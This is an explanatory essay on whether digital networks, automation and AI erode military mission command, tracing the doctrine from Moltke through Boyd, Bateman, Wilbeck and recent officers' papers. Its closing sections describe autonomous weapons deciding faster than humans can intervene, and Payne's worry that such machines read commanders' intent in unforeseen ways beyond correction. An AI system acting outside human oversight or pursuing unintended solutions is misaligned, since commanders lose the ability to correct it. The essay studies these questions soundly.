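# Whether Automation and AI Undermine Mission Command by Making War Faster Than Commanders Can Follow

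## What mission command is and why it depends on speed

Mission command is a way of commanding in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Most Western armies aspire to it. They trace it to *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), a practice of the Prussian and later the German army, and they value it largely because a leader on the spot can act before a distant headquarters has heard the news. Its value therefore depends partly on technology. Since the 1990s officers and scholars have argued that digital networks, and now artificial intelligence, will end it. Some expect headquarters to see and decide so quickly that commanders no longer have a reason to delegate. Others expect weapons to act too quickly for anyone, at headquarters or at the front, to make decisions. Both arguments concern speed, which is only part of the case for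 mission command.

### Who decides what

NATO's senior manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), lists mission command as one of four basic tenets and defines it as "centralized intent and decentralized execution". A longer NATO wording adds that this style of command describes the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in the Defence Horizon Journal, quotes the longer wording but objects to the word "execution". The objection is fair, because every army leaves execution to its troops, however controlling its generals are. Under mission command, subordinates must also be able to choose the method.

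Detailed command is the opposite style, in which superiors prescribe the method as well as the aim. The article gives the Russian army as its example and cites observers who attribute Ukraine's tactical edge in the early months of the 2022 invasion to mission command. Most armies use some of each. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) lists breaching an obstacle, landing troops by helicopter, and crossing a river as operations that need tight central control because many units must act together in a short time. The balance can also shift within one operation. A helicopter assault needs exact timing during the flight and landing, but much less detailed direction once the troops are fighting on the ground.

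The manual defines mission command as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. An army has to establish several of these long before a battle. A colonel who has never seen a captain handle a company has little reason to trust that captain, and a captain who expects punishment for an honest mistake will ask permission before acting. Mission orders tell subordinates what result to achieve without prescribing how to achieve it. Disciplined initiative means acting without orders, or departing from orders that no longer fit, while still serving the commander's aim.

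The other parts of mission command depend on commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates carry on "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, and clear enough that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The manual's example is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses S. Grant, the Union's commanding general in the American Civil War, to William T. Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and to get as far into the enemy's country as possible. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," Grant wrote, and asked Sherman to send one back. Sherman replied within a week with a plan. He also went beyond the literal task by promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

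The U.S. Army's first reason for using mission command is speed. According to the manual's introduction, Army forces must make and carry out decisions faster than the enemy, and the Army "therefore" adopts mission command.

### Moltke's short orders

The usual account of mission command's origins is also about speed. In the eighteenth century Frederick the Great of Prussia could direct a battle from one hilltop. His armies usually numbered between 20,000 and 37,000 men in a battle, and about 60,000 at most, according to *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015), a German officer's study of two centuries of practice. After the French Revolution armies grew far larger and had to spread out, because they could not all move on one road or feed themselves from one district. Prussia learned the consequences in 1806, when Napoleon crushed its slow, formal army at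 Jena and Auerstedt. Better rifles and artillery then forced units further apart on the battlefield. *Auftragstaktik, or Directive Control, in Joint and Combined Operations* (Keithly and Ferris, 1999) points out that by the mid-nineteenth century junior officers often could not consult their superiors.

Helmuth von Moltke, who took over the Prussian general staff in 1857, turned this into a rule for writing orders. According to the historian Jörg Muth's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* (The Strategy Bridge, 2016), the length and detail of the orders at the staff's 1858 war games appalled Moltke, who ruled that an order should contain only what subordinates cannot determine for themselves. Muth thinks nobody has since produced a better definition of mission command. Moltke's 1869 instructions for commanders of large units extended the idea: "The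 higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be."

Prussian officers argued about mission command for some thirty years, in journals and in the mess, before the drill regulations of 1888 made it official. In the foreword, the emperor threatened to force officers into retirement if they narrowed their subordinates' leeway. The 1906 edition justified this leeway on the grounds that events easily overtake orders from the rear, so "timely action is often only possible upon independent decision". A subordinate whose order was out of date had a duty to change it, report the change and answer for it. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 similarly told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived.

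Sonnenberger also describes the German army's approach today. Subordinates may freely choose how to carry out a mission. They may abandon the mission itself only if the situation has changed so fundamentally that the superior, knowing what they know, would not have given the same order. The matter must also be urgent, and the subordinate must be unable to reach the superior or to wait for an answer.

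### Herrera's objections

This account makes *Auftragstaktik* look like a remedy for slow messages, and a contributor to Small Wars Journal calls it a direct response to the limits of communications. If that were the whole explanation, faster messages would make *Auftragstaktik* unnecessary and the pessimists would already be right. Any forecast for mission command therefore depends partly on why it arose.

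In 2022 the military historian Ricardo A. Herrera attacked the tidy account of mission command's German origins in "History, Mission Command, and the Auftragstaktik Infatuation", an article for the U.S. Army's journal Military Review. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which offers the technological explanation, concedes in a note that Herrera's account is more nuanced, corrects modern misreadings, and shows American mission command to be at best a half-hearted copy of the original. Herrera concludes, in a passage that the blog smoothiex12 (2025) reposted, that mission command is "far more American, and far less German than doctrine pretends". American officers had their own habits of delegation, which Herrera thinks need no foreign pedigree. He objects to careless history, writing that "a conjured past is worse than no past at all", but he does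 not dismiss German practice as worthless.

The Army's manual gives the complaint some support. Its cursory history dates the battle of Jena to 1809, three years late, and calls the 1870 war between France and Prussia "Franco-Russian". Grant's letter to Sherman, which appears a few pages later, is a better precedent for mission command than anything in that passage, and it was not influenced by Moltke.

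Other writers disagree about where the German practice came from. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) traces it partly to the independence that Prussian society already allowed its officers. Muth finds its beginnings in the seventeenth century. The historian Stephan Leistenschneider places them in the reforms that followed a change of regent in 1858. These accounts cannot all be right, but each gives culture or politics a role that the technological explanation leaves out. Distance made delegation useful, but it was not enough to make armies delegate, since every large European army of the 1860s had the same problem and the others adopted the Prussian solution only after Prussia had beaten Austria and France.

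The Germans practised mission command less purely than admirers suppose. Between the world wars, German officers debated in their journals whether radio had reduced the need for independence, an earlier version of today's argument. The historian Marco Sigg later studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception, partly because communications had improved and partly because senior commanders habitually led from the front and so stayed close by. A contributor to NDU Press (2020), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, objects on similar grounds to critics who fault American mission command for falling short of a Prusso-German ideal. An article for the Australian Army Research Centre argues that writers use the term so loosely that each ends up with their own version of it.

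A forecast about mission command therefore can't rely on the story of how the doctrine began. If speed makes delegation necessary, it should be possible to show how without citing Moltke.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the modern discussion of speed in war uses the vocabulary of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd began with air combat and described a cycle of four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, now known as the OODA loop. A pilot observes an enemy aircraft, orients by working out what the sighting means, decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out. By then the enemy has moved, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed.

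Readers tend to overlook orientation. Boyd saw it as the step in which people use their training, experience and cultural background to interpret what they observe, and the scholar James Johnson has argued that the theory loses its point without it. If a side misunderstands the situation, going through the loop faster only leads it to make mistakes sooner.

Boyd used the same scheme to explain German success in the Second World War. On this reading, mission command is a kind of contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior in return allows wide freedom over how to do so. Because the two already understand each other, they can leave much unsaid, which saves time. A lieutenant who can decide without asking a superior also avoids two delays in the loop, one while a message travels between observing and deciding, and another while a message travels between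 deciding and acting.

The standard terms for a person's role in controlling an automated weapon also come from the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it is running. These labels describe what the designers allow a person to do, not whether the person has time to do it.

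### A timing model

A small model makes the dependence on speed explicit. It is an illustration only, and its round numbers are made up.

Call the time that the leader on the spot needs to decide the *local time*, L. Call the time that a headquarters needs the *headquarters time*, H. It has three parts, because a report must go up, somebody must decide, and an order must come down. Each further level of command that wants a say adds its own share. Finally, the *window for action*, W, is the time before the situation changes so much that a decision comes too late. Delegation wins on speed when

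L < W < H,

that is, when the leader on the spot can decide inside the window and the headquarters cannot.

| Case | Local time | Headquarters time | Window for action | Who can decide in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corps commander using riders | 10 minutes | 150 minutes | 60 minutes | Only the leader on the spot |
| Battalion commander with live video | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 10 minutes | Either |
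| Ship under missile attack | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | Neither |

Moltke's rule suits an army whose orders travel by rider very well. Suppose a gap opens in the enemy line and will stay open for an hour. The brigade commander facing it needs ten minutes to decide to attack. If the brigade commander asks the corps commander instead, a rider takes 60 minutes to reach headquarters, the corps commander thinks for 30, and a second rider takes 60 minutes to bring back the answer. The order to attack arrives after 150 minutes, 90 minutes after the gap has closed. Even an instant answer from the corps commander would come too late, because the gap closes just as the first rider arrives.

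Suppose a battalion commander now has a drone with a live video feed. An enemy mortar crew sets up in a farmyard and will leave in ten minutes. The platoon leader nearby can decide in 30 seconds. The battalion commander needs 90 seconds: 5 to get the picture, 60 to decide and 25 to pass the order by radio. The platoon leader is still a minute faster, but both have more than eight minutes to spare, so the difference matters very little. Speed is therefore no longer a reason to delegate, and central control becomes possible.

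Intervening may or may not be wise. The battalion commander may know of a friendly patrol behind the farm, or may be interfering simply because the picture is there, as Keithly and Ferris think some American commanders did in Vietnam when they directed junior officers from helicopters overhead. The 90-second figure also depends on the commander watching only this feed. In 1996 Robert Bateman forecast that mission command would die with the last company commander to work without digital equipment. His forecast assumes that war in general will resemble the video case.

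Delegating the decision does not give the ship enough time. Its radar picks up a missile 20 seconds from impact, and an interceptor needs 18 of those seconds to launch and meet the missile at a safe distance, which leaves 2 seconds to decide. An officer on board needs 10 seconds to recognise the threat, judge it and give the order, and fleet headquarters would need 2 minutes. Delegating from the fleet to the ship saves 110 seconds, but the order still comes too late. With a human in the loop, the interceptor launches 8 seconds late, and a human on the loop cannot veto the launch in time. This is why navies fit ships with automatic defences. The captain can still decide beforehand when to switch the system to automatic and what it may fire at.

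New technology usually changes more than one of these numbers. Radio shortens headquarters time, but when the enemy has it too, it also shortens the window, because the enemy's reserves hear about the gap sooner. If a headquarters halves its own time while the window shrinks to a quarter, it is less likely than before to act before the window closes. Faster staff work alone therefore doesn't settle whether central decisions will come in time.

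The model also treats the length of the window as known, but in a real fight nobody knows it. The brigade commander can't tell whether the gap will last one hour or three, and has to guess whether there is time to ask. The German condition, that the subordinate must be unable to wait, leaves that guess to the subordinate. An army that punishes wrong guesses will soon have officers who always ask, even when the calculation favors acting. Trust and risk acceptance, which look like soft items on the Army's list, therefore affect speed directly.

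### Reasons to delegate that do not depend on speed

Suppose headquarters time fell to almost nothing. Some of the case for mission command would survive.

One reason is local knowledge. The U.S. Army holds that subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors, and it warns commanders that their information systems don't convey everything they would learn from a visit. Drone footage of a farmyard doesn't show that the platoon there has gone two nights without sleep, or that half of it arrived last week. Some of this can be reported to headquarters if somebody thinks to do it, but the platoon leader already knows it. Better sensors narrow this advantage and sometimes reverse it, since a headquarters may see an enemy column that the platoon cannot.

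Communications also fail, and enemies try to disrupt them. The model treats a dead radio as an infinite headquarters time, but subordinates need preparation however fast the link usually is. At Aboukir Bay, the British admiral Horatio Nelson fought a French fleet in the dark, when signals were hard to read. He considered the night an advantage because each captain understood the plan and hardly needed signals. Subordinates can't learn to act this way on the day the network fails. The U.S. Army's manual quotes a warning from Ernest King, the American admiral of the Second World War, that subordinates accustomed to detailed orders will be afraid to act when active operations begin. So an army that centralises whenever its links work will have subordinates who are untrained in making decisions when the links fail, a weakness that a comparison of response times doesn't measure.

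The last reason is that a commander's attention is limited. According to the Army's manual, no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires. Moltke had warned that commanders who keep intervening take over work that belongs to others, ruin those people's effectiveness, and take on more tasks than they can do. Faster links do not reduce this load and may add to it, since more reports arrive each hour. The Army also expects commanders to spend more of their time on future operations the more senior they are, and a general who is steering a platoon by video is not doing that work.

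## The view that digital command pulls decisions upward

Officers who expect good communications to end mission command are thinking of cases like the battalion commander with the live video feed. They argue that if a headquarters can see the farmyard and reach the platoon in time, it will sooner or later give the order itself, and a generation of captains will learn to wait for it. This argument appeared in American military journals within a few years of the 1991 Gulf War, and American officers writing about AI in 2025 repeated it with few changes.

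### Leonhard's doubts

In the early 1990s, US Army doctrine was moving the other way, toward mission command. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) score the doctrines, technologies and operations of 1989 to 1993 from minus one to plus one, separately for doctrine and practice. They treat the period's technologies as both obstacles and aids to mission command, and they read the 1993 edition of the Army's main operations manual as a correction in its favour.

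A year later Major Robert R. Leonhard published "The Death of Mission Tactics" in Army magazine (July 1994). He was an unlikely critic because he belonged to the school of manoeuvre warfare, which aims to beat an enemy by moving and deciding faster and usually treats mission command as the main way to do so. The Marine major Eric Walters summarises Leonhard's case in order to answer it in *Is Mission Control the Weakness of Maneuver Warfare?*, an article for the Marine Corps Gazette. Leonhard thought modern information technology was helping to end mission tactics. He also argued that, technology aside, mission control (another name for mission command) "fails at least as much as it succeeds". He worried that a battle could be lost because subordinates used their initiative in ways that did not fit together. His only example was the German general Heinz Guderian at Yelnia in 1941. Walters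 thinks this example does not support so broad a claim.

The principle behind the forecast comes from Leonhard's book of the same year, *Fighting by Minutes*. Major Christopher Wilbeck quotes it in *Command in the Objective Force*, a monograph he wrote at an Army staff school in 2002 and 2003: "a good decision that comes five minutes late becomes a bad decision". Officers normally cite this kind of rule to support delegation, because headquarters is normally the one that decides late. But the rule doesn't specify who should decide, so it supports leaving the decision to the general once a network lets the general decide on time and with a wider view.

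Leonhard did not end up an enthusiast for central control. *A Concept for Command and Control*, a later essay he wrote with Buchanan and colleagues, calls above all for flexibility.

### Bateman's battalion

Captain Robert L. Bateman developed this forecast in detail in "Force XXI and the Death of Auftragstaktik", published in January 1996 in ARMOR, the U.S. Army's magazine for tank and cavalry officers. Force XXI was the Army's 1990s programme to link its vehicles and headquarters digitally. Bateman then commanded a company in the 1st Cavalry Division, which already had much of this equipment. According to a letter in the same issue, the division's commander could find every platoon leader on a terminal, and division commanders might very soon begin to control platoons.

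Bateman starts from the familiar argument that decisions should be delegated because the commander at the front usually knows more than anyone further back. A senior officer who wanted to influence a fight had to drive forward to see it, as the head of the 4th Armored Division did in France in 1944.

Force XXI reverses this. Inside the battalion's command vehicle, monitors of up to 30 inches show every friendly vehicle, the known enemy positions and the state of supplies, and a staff helps the commander read them. The company commander stands in a tank turret with a 12-inch screen under the deck, which shows one thing at a time and can be obscured by mud or sunlight. Zooming out makes the symbols too small to read, and scrolling loses the overall picture. The company commander can therefore access nearly all the information the battalion has, but can't view it together. Bateman concludes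 that for the first time in history a commander at the front knows less about the immediate surroundings than a superior in the rear.

He then imagines an attack. Companies that used to cover a mile now cover several, because their vehicles can track one another. A drone picks up the heat of enemy tanks starting their engines right beside one of the platoons, and a new symbol appears on the battalion commander's display. The battalion commander radios the platoon leader directly, describes the threat and says what to do. The lieutenant is miles from the company commander and has no time to check, so he or she obeys. The company commander finds that the order was right only afterwards, when rewinding the display.

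Later the battalion is breaking through an obstacle when a radar aircraft shows the enemy's reserve moving up by an unexpected route. The battalion commander orders the friendly reserve to a shelf of ground beyond the next hill. The reserve's company commander protests because the small screen shows only an exposed forward slope facing an enemy of unknown strength. The battalion commander, who has seen the shelf through a drone, repeats the order, then turns in a swivel chair and uses a cursor to direct artillery onto the place where the enemy will arrive, and the attack succeeds.

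The company commanders conclude from the day that "Higher does know better." Bateman is most concerned about what happens to these officers over a career. They will have held company commands that were "glorified platoon leader positions", with a superior making the interesting decisions, and some will go on to command battalions and brigades. Bateman predicts that "Auftragstaktik will have died with the last non-digital company command", because a tradition of independent judgement can't survive in people who have never exercised any.

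### A headquarters that catches up

Bateman called centralisation in the Army "an effective method to increase our own decision cycle speed" beyond that of any potential enemy, and said it might save lives. His forecast therefore depends on headquarters catching up with events, and has little in common with the fear that war will outrun commanders altogether. In the timing model, the tanks beside the platoon are a case of H < W < L. The headquarters can decide inside the window, but the leader on the spot cannot, because the leader doesn't know that the tanks are there.

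The story is persuasive because it doesn't require a foolish or vain commander. Each intervention is correct, and the damage comes from their combined effect. But the story generously assumes that the sensors find every enemy that matters, the radio always works, and the commander reads the picture correctly both times. If the drone had mistaken a burning truck for a tank, the lieutenant would have turned the platoon toward an enemy that wasn't there, on an order that nobody in between had time to question.

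The two incidents also do not show that better information alone pulls decisions upward. The lieutenant did not know about the tanks on the flank, and the battalion commander could have sent a warning just as quickly without instructions. The lieutenant could see which fold in the ground would hide the platoon. Deciding when to use the reserve is the battalion commander's job under any style of command, so that order was detailed only in choosing the exact piece of ground. Better information at headquarters makes it possible to prescribe the method, and may make it tempting, but something else must lead the commander to give an order instead of a warning.

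Bateman partly allows for this. Early in the article he writes that the harm will follow "unless great care is taken to avoid it" and that a level of command "may" lose its value. By the last paragraph he has dropped these qualifications and says the tradition cannot survive. He did propose a test at the Army's National Training Center in California, which has a facility where analysts watch whole exercises on screens. He suggested putting a battalion commander there with full communications to see whether command of the battalion centralises around that person.

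### Wilbeck's Roman general

Wilbeck accepted the same premises but drew a more optimistic conclusion, that the Army should want central control in some circumstances. He wrote about the Objective Force, the networked army the US was then planning, and objected that its planners endorsed mission command without asking whether it was still justified given the technology.

Wilbeck's argument rests on the Army's expectation that a commander in battle will visualise the situation, describe what should happen and direct others to do it. A Roman general could do all three during the fighting, because the battlefield was small enough to see and the legions had rehearsed a limited set of formations and manoeuvres that he could order by standards and bugles. Centurions still used their initiative, but the general had the better view and so was better placed to decide. Once armies had spread too far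 for this, German generals could visualise the situation only before the battle, so the Germans adopted mission command. On Wilbeck's account, then, armies use mission command when their commanders cannot see the battle, and a network that shows everyone the same live map lets commanders see it again.

Wilbeck supports this by pointing to the Romans, who usually beat tribal armies whose warriors prized individual initiative. The comparison is weak because, by his own description, the tribes had no permanent units and no way to pass orders once a battle had begun, so they could hardly have used either style of command well.

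He is more persuasive on why a senior commander might still decide better when everybody sees the same map. He borrows the psychologist Gary Klein's idea of recognition-primed decisions. Under time pressure, experienced people don't compare options but recognise the kind of situation they face, think of a course of action that fits, run it through in their heads and act. If this depends on experience, the most senior officer should be the quickest as well as the best, and that officer also has the larger staff to make sense of the data. But Klein developed the idea largely by studying fire commanders, who were standing at the fire. A general with thirty years' service recognises patterns from battlefields seen in person, and a map of symbols leaves out many of the cues.

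Wilbeck exempts the lowest levels for a similar reason: "No amount of networking or streaming video will ever replace the five senses." He thinks platoons and companies should keep mission command, while the general running a campaign should use detailed command when units need close coordination or the situation suddenly changes. Bateman had expected nearly the opposite, since his battalion commander reaches straight down to a platoon. Wilbeck adds that if the general can't see the battle, explain the plan or pass orders in near-real time, mission command will almost always be the better choice.

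He is less relaxed about whether commanders will use the power. Following the sociologist James Beniger, he expects an organisation that can exert close control to do so naturally, unless somebody deliberately tries to prevent it.

### Simonetti and Tripodi on automation

Bateman and Wilbeck wrote about networks that carry information to people. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020), Rosario Simonetti, an Italian lieutenant colonel, and Paolo Tripodi, a scholar, extend the forecast to machines that also interpret that information.

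Simonetti and Tripodi go through Boyd's loop step by step. Sensors speed up observation, software that sorts and interprets data speeds up orientation, and autonomous weapons speed up action. They think decision will still need a person with judgement and experience, but that automation changes who that person is. Many people had to decide when the other three steps took hours and happened in many places. Once software brings the whole picture to one place and weapons carry out an order at once, one person can decide for everybody, and they expect that person to be at the top of the chain of command.

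When a strategic commander can watch a squad, the headquarters between them lose their purpose and may be bypassed or disappear. Simonetti and Tripodi compare the change to a coach becoming a chess player. They think Western governments will welcome it because those governments want certainty before committing troops and few casualties afterwards. They cite Afghanistan, where the theatre commander often had the authority to approve targets for squad or platoon operations.

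Machine advice also pulls decisions upward. A staff exists to tell leaders things they don't know, including things they don't want to hear. Simonetti and Tripodi expect leaders to treat a system that offers instant recommendations as an "all-seeing oracle" and to consult it in place of the staff. They argue that it would make even leaders with no experience of war feel more in command, and would spare them the hard thinking that a grave decision demands. They worry most that a president who sees a quick, apparently riskless option on a screen, with no general in the room to question it, may start a preventive war. They recommend keeping senior officers between the machine and the politician.

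Part of this argument conflicts with the rest. To show how fast future war will be, they quote a Marine general, James Cartwright, who predicted in 2007 that the decision cycle would shrink to microseconds. No person can decide that fast, whatever their rank. Centralising human decisions makes sense while people still have time to make them, but on the shortest timescales their own evidence suggests that machines would decide.

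The argument about staffs looks sounder now than it did in 2020. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans for a complex operation in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. The software's vendor had cleaned and translated the data first, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds. *The Machine Staff* recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving the part that coordinates and answers for it largely intact.

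Smaller staffs need not pull decisions upward, though. They are easier to disperse and hide, and a battalion with a good planning tool might need less help from division. The stronger support for Simonetti and Tripodi is that such tools choose what a commander looks at. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, AI systems filter the information and shape the options, so commanders judge the software's priorities instead of the raw situation. A staff officer would have to notice what the software left out before disagreeing with it.

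### France in 1940 and Iraq in 2003

Simonetti and Tripodi illustrate the change with two armoured advances. In the 1940 invasion of France, the German 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions, and headquarters lacked the technology to direct it in detail. In the 2003 march on Baghdad, the U.S. 1st Marine Division also made many of its own decisions, but its entire chain of command watched from afar because higher headquarters "wanted to know where Land Component units were". The network could have supported detailed control, so the Marines' autonomy was, in Simonetti and Tripodi's words, "a matter of choice of the upper command echelons".

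Before radio networks, generals who disliked delegation mostly had to accept it. Now they can choose whether to delegate, and a nervous week or a political scandal could lead them to stop.

The historical argument is shakier on both sides. The Germans of 1940 had radios, and how they used them was partly a choice. The Marine Corps Association's *Digital Command and Control* says that armies with a centralising tradition used each new means of communication to manage battles from further back. It names the German army as the exception, because its divisions gave orders orally and used the radio mainly so that subordinates could report progress. If that is right, habit mattered in 1940 as well as in 2003.

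It is also unclear whether anyone could have steered the 2003 advance from the rear. Locating one's own units is easier than locating the enemy, and a headquarters can follow every Marine vehicle on a map without knowing what is waiting at the next bridge. The Marines also kept their autonomy while under observation, contrary to what Bateman's forecast would suggest. Autonomy was scarcer in the counterinsurgency campaigns that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* describes "massive layers of people and technology" overseeing those campaigns, with mission command surviving only as an exception, or where communications failed or subordinates ignored their superiors.

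### The forecast in the age of AI

Writers since 2020 have given further reasons why commanders might be less restrained next time. In the Marine Corps Gazette's *The Fantasy of MCDP 1* (2020), Lieutenant Colonel Drake argued that *Warfighting*, the Marines' basic manual, had hardened into dogma, and he criticized mission tactics among other things. traditionalRIGHT's *The View From Olympus*, a reply to Drake, quotes his argument that armies designed mission tactics to do without constant instruction from above because "constant instruction was impossible", and that it is now possible. Drake adds that young people now grow up expecting constant connection. On this view, lieutenants who would rather ask for instructions also push decisions upward.

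The U.S. Army has published summaries of recent officers' papers on AI and mission command, and several of the papers are pessimistic. Captain Stephanie Albanese (2025) expects AI to give every level of command the same live information at once. Senior commanders would then have all they need to decide quickly, and may sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency". Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. A tactical commander uses some initiative and departs slightly from what superiors expected. They see this on their data feed and feel compelled to step in. After this happens enough times, trust erodes and subordinates lose the habit of making decisions.

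Corrado's account is more troubling because it requires only that headquarters can see a subordinate doing something odd, even if headquarters is no faster or better informed. An officer who took an unexpected road in 1940 could explain it that evening, after it had worked. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* quotes Chuck Kamps, a professor at an Air Force staff college, as saying that the new technology is "like crack" for generals.

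Captain Esther Yoon's 2021 paper, in the same collection, argues instead that networks connecting every platform to one operations centre do damage by spreading responsibility over a large staff, because people who share responsibility avoid risk. Such a headquarters might see everything and still decide slowly, losing the speed advantage that Bateman conceded to it.

These officers do not all agree. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald (2025) starts from the same shared picture as Albanese but concludes that it frees subordinates to act on their own, as advocates of networked war predicted in the 1990s.

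### Walters's reply

Walters wrote in the mid-1990s against both Leonhard and the advocates of synchronisation, which means arranging in advance which unit does what, where and when. Much of his reply also applies to Bateman, whom he did not mention.

He first disputes what counts as central control. Mission command, he argues, includes the commander's intent and a designated main effort, so critics who equate it with initiative alone see it failing whenever a general intervenes. Rommel and Patton sometimes took over a unit or placed a single gun themselves, but only rarely and at the critical point, when it was quicker than briefing somebody who had misread the situation. Even from the front, they normally gave mission orders. By that standard, Bateman's battalion commander does nothing wrong when he warns a platoon about tanks it cannot see. Intervention becomes a problem when it is routine.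 A general who had to drive to the critical point could be at only one a day, but screens remove that limit.

Walters also grants that central control works against some enemies. The German commander Manstein took Sevastopol in 1942 by a slow, methodical siege, and in 1991 the US Army's centrally controlled attack beat Iraqi forces that Walters calls "relatively inert". When the enemy is passive, detailed control coordinates better and is still fast enough. But the plan rests on assumptions about what the enemy will do. When these turn out badly wrong, a centralised force has to discover the error, make a new plan and regain control of its units before it can act, and by then the opportunity has passed. Walters writes that "We suffered no major surprises in the Gulf War," but he expects later enemies to cause some.

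Walters's objection is strong against control by timetable but weaker against digital command, because Bateman's commander isn't following a timetable. When the enemy reserve does something unexpected, the radar shows it and the commander sends a new order within minutes. Wilbeck argues that detailed command doesn't have to mean command by plan and can be exercised during the battle. The objection holds against a networked headquarters only if live sensors can't substitute for foresight, either because the enemy blinds them or because the commander misunderstands what they show.

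Recent experience gives some reason to expect both lost communications and inaccurate pictures of the battlefield. Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026) reports that Russian jamming in Ukraine has cut units off, forcing small-unit leaders to make consequential decisions with little guidance. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told the paper that a commander's picture and the real one "can drift apart in minutes". John Spencer, a retired Army officer, said, "The all-seeing eye is a myth." Neither officer offered measurements, and a headquarters that loses its picture one day in five might still win by central control on the other four, but it would need captains who can decide alone on the fifth.

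Walters and Bateman agree on this point. Marines who practise only detailed control, Walters warns, will use "the one and only tool they know how to wield", whatever the situation. He admits that mission command is much harder to learn. A staff can pick up the basics of synchronisation in a few classes and field exercises, but mission command needs units that stay together, leaders who can explain what they want, and superiors who tolerate mistakes. The Marine Corps of his day had constant turnover and a "zero defect" attitude, and many Marines privately doubted that it could make mission command work.

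Walters also does not claim that the historical evidence settles the matter. Nobody had counted how often subordinates' initiative contributed to a defeat, and he suggested that staff college students study the question. He persists because an army can change its own habits, however painfully, but cannot make its enemies predictable. He notes that the Prussians made such a change after their defeat in 1806.

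## The view that machine speed leaves no human to delegate to

Walters and Bateman both wanted captains who could decide alone when the network fails. Some forecasters doubt that those captains will have time to decide anything. In Bateman's imagined battle, people gave every order, and the dispute was over who should give them. But if events move too fast for anyone to recognise them, as in the timing model's ship-attack case, a lieutenant will be too late just as a general would, and either a machine will decide or nobody will.

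An Air Force engineer, Lieutenant Colonel William McClure, combined this forecast with the older one in *Technology and Command* (McClure, 2000). He described two older alternatives to mission command, in which a commander directs troops in person or scripts the battle beforehand, as Frederick the Great did. McClure thought mission command suited rich armies that could survive one unit's failure, and expected smaller forces with better sensors to gradually return to direct control. One commander would then receive too much information, too fast, for a human mind to absorb. So commanders would turn to a "machine commander", software that makes and carries out decisions instead of advising on them.

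Nineteenth-century armies solved the problem of too much information by delegating to people, so it doesn't by itself require a machine. McClure's last step holds only if the tempo is also too fast for those people, which depends on the actual times involved.

### Cartwright's hundred seconds

In 2007 General James Cartwright headed US Strategic Command, which combined the nuclear forces with missile defence and cyber operations. Simonetti and Tripodi quote his remark about microseconds from a speech he gave that February, *AFEI Conference* (2007), in which he was talking about data. He told the audience that an adversary could steal a country's intellectual capital by way of a satellite 23,000 miles up "in microseconds", and said, "That's the decision cycle that we're going to deal with in the future."

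The figure was a slip, because light needs about a quarter of a second for that trip. Two weeks later, in his *NDIA Conference* speech (2007), Cartwright gave a better one, 300 milliseconds for a virus travelling from Baghdad to Seattle by the same route. He also allowed about 100 seconds to identify a missile launch and act on it. The national procedure after a launch was a telephone conference. Cartwright complained that he couldn't get a call through in that time, and that people on the call spent most of it finding out what was happening.

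A hundred seconds is too short for a conference but long enough for one trained officer with the authority to act, so the decision can be delegated in the ordinary way. Nobody can react usefully in 300 milliseconds. Cartwright nevertheless prescribed the same remedy for both: "machine to machine, intervention by exception", with people writing the rules beforehand. He admitted that this would disenfranchise everyone who thought they had a vote.

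Cartwright supported delegating to people. In the February speech he described giving his component commands powers that he himself lacked, and he called it "absolutely the wrong way" for somebody in Washington or Omaha, where he had his headquarters, to tell regional commanders how to do their business. He also said that an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound still needs 20 hours to reach the other side of the earth.

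### A subordinate that is not a person

In November 2015 Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, published a blog post on what this would mean for mission command, *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (Payne, 2015). He had always doubted the complaint that generals with video feeds would run every platoon, because generals have too little attention to spare. He suspected that subordinates more often police themselves, avoiding the best course of action for fear that somebody is watching.

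He argues that autonomous weapons push authority back toward the front. Consulting a superior distorts the message, takes time and gives the enemy a communications link to attack, and a machine that decides on the spot avoids all three problems. This reasoning resembles the Prussian case for delegation. But the local decision-maker is no longer human, and the senior commander loses control over how the machine interprets and carries out the intent.

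A commander never fully controls how a captain reads an order either, but Payne thinks the problem is worse with machines because people often discover what they want, and how much they will sacrifice for it, only as events unfold. A colonel who has second thoughts can radio the captain, who may already have guessed them. A machine that finishes the engagement in seconds gives the colonel no time to reconsider. The machine may also find a solution that nobody foresaw when writing its goals.

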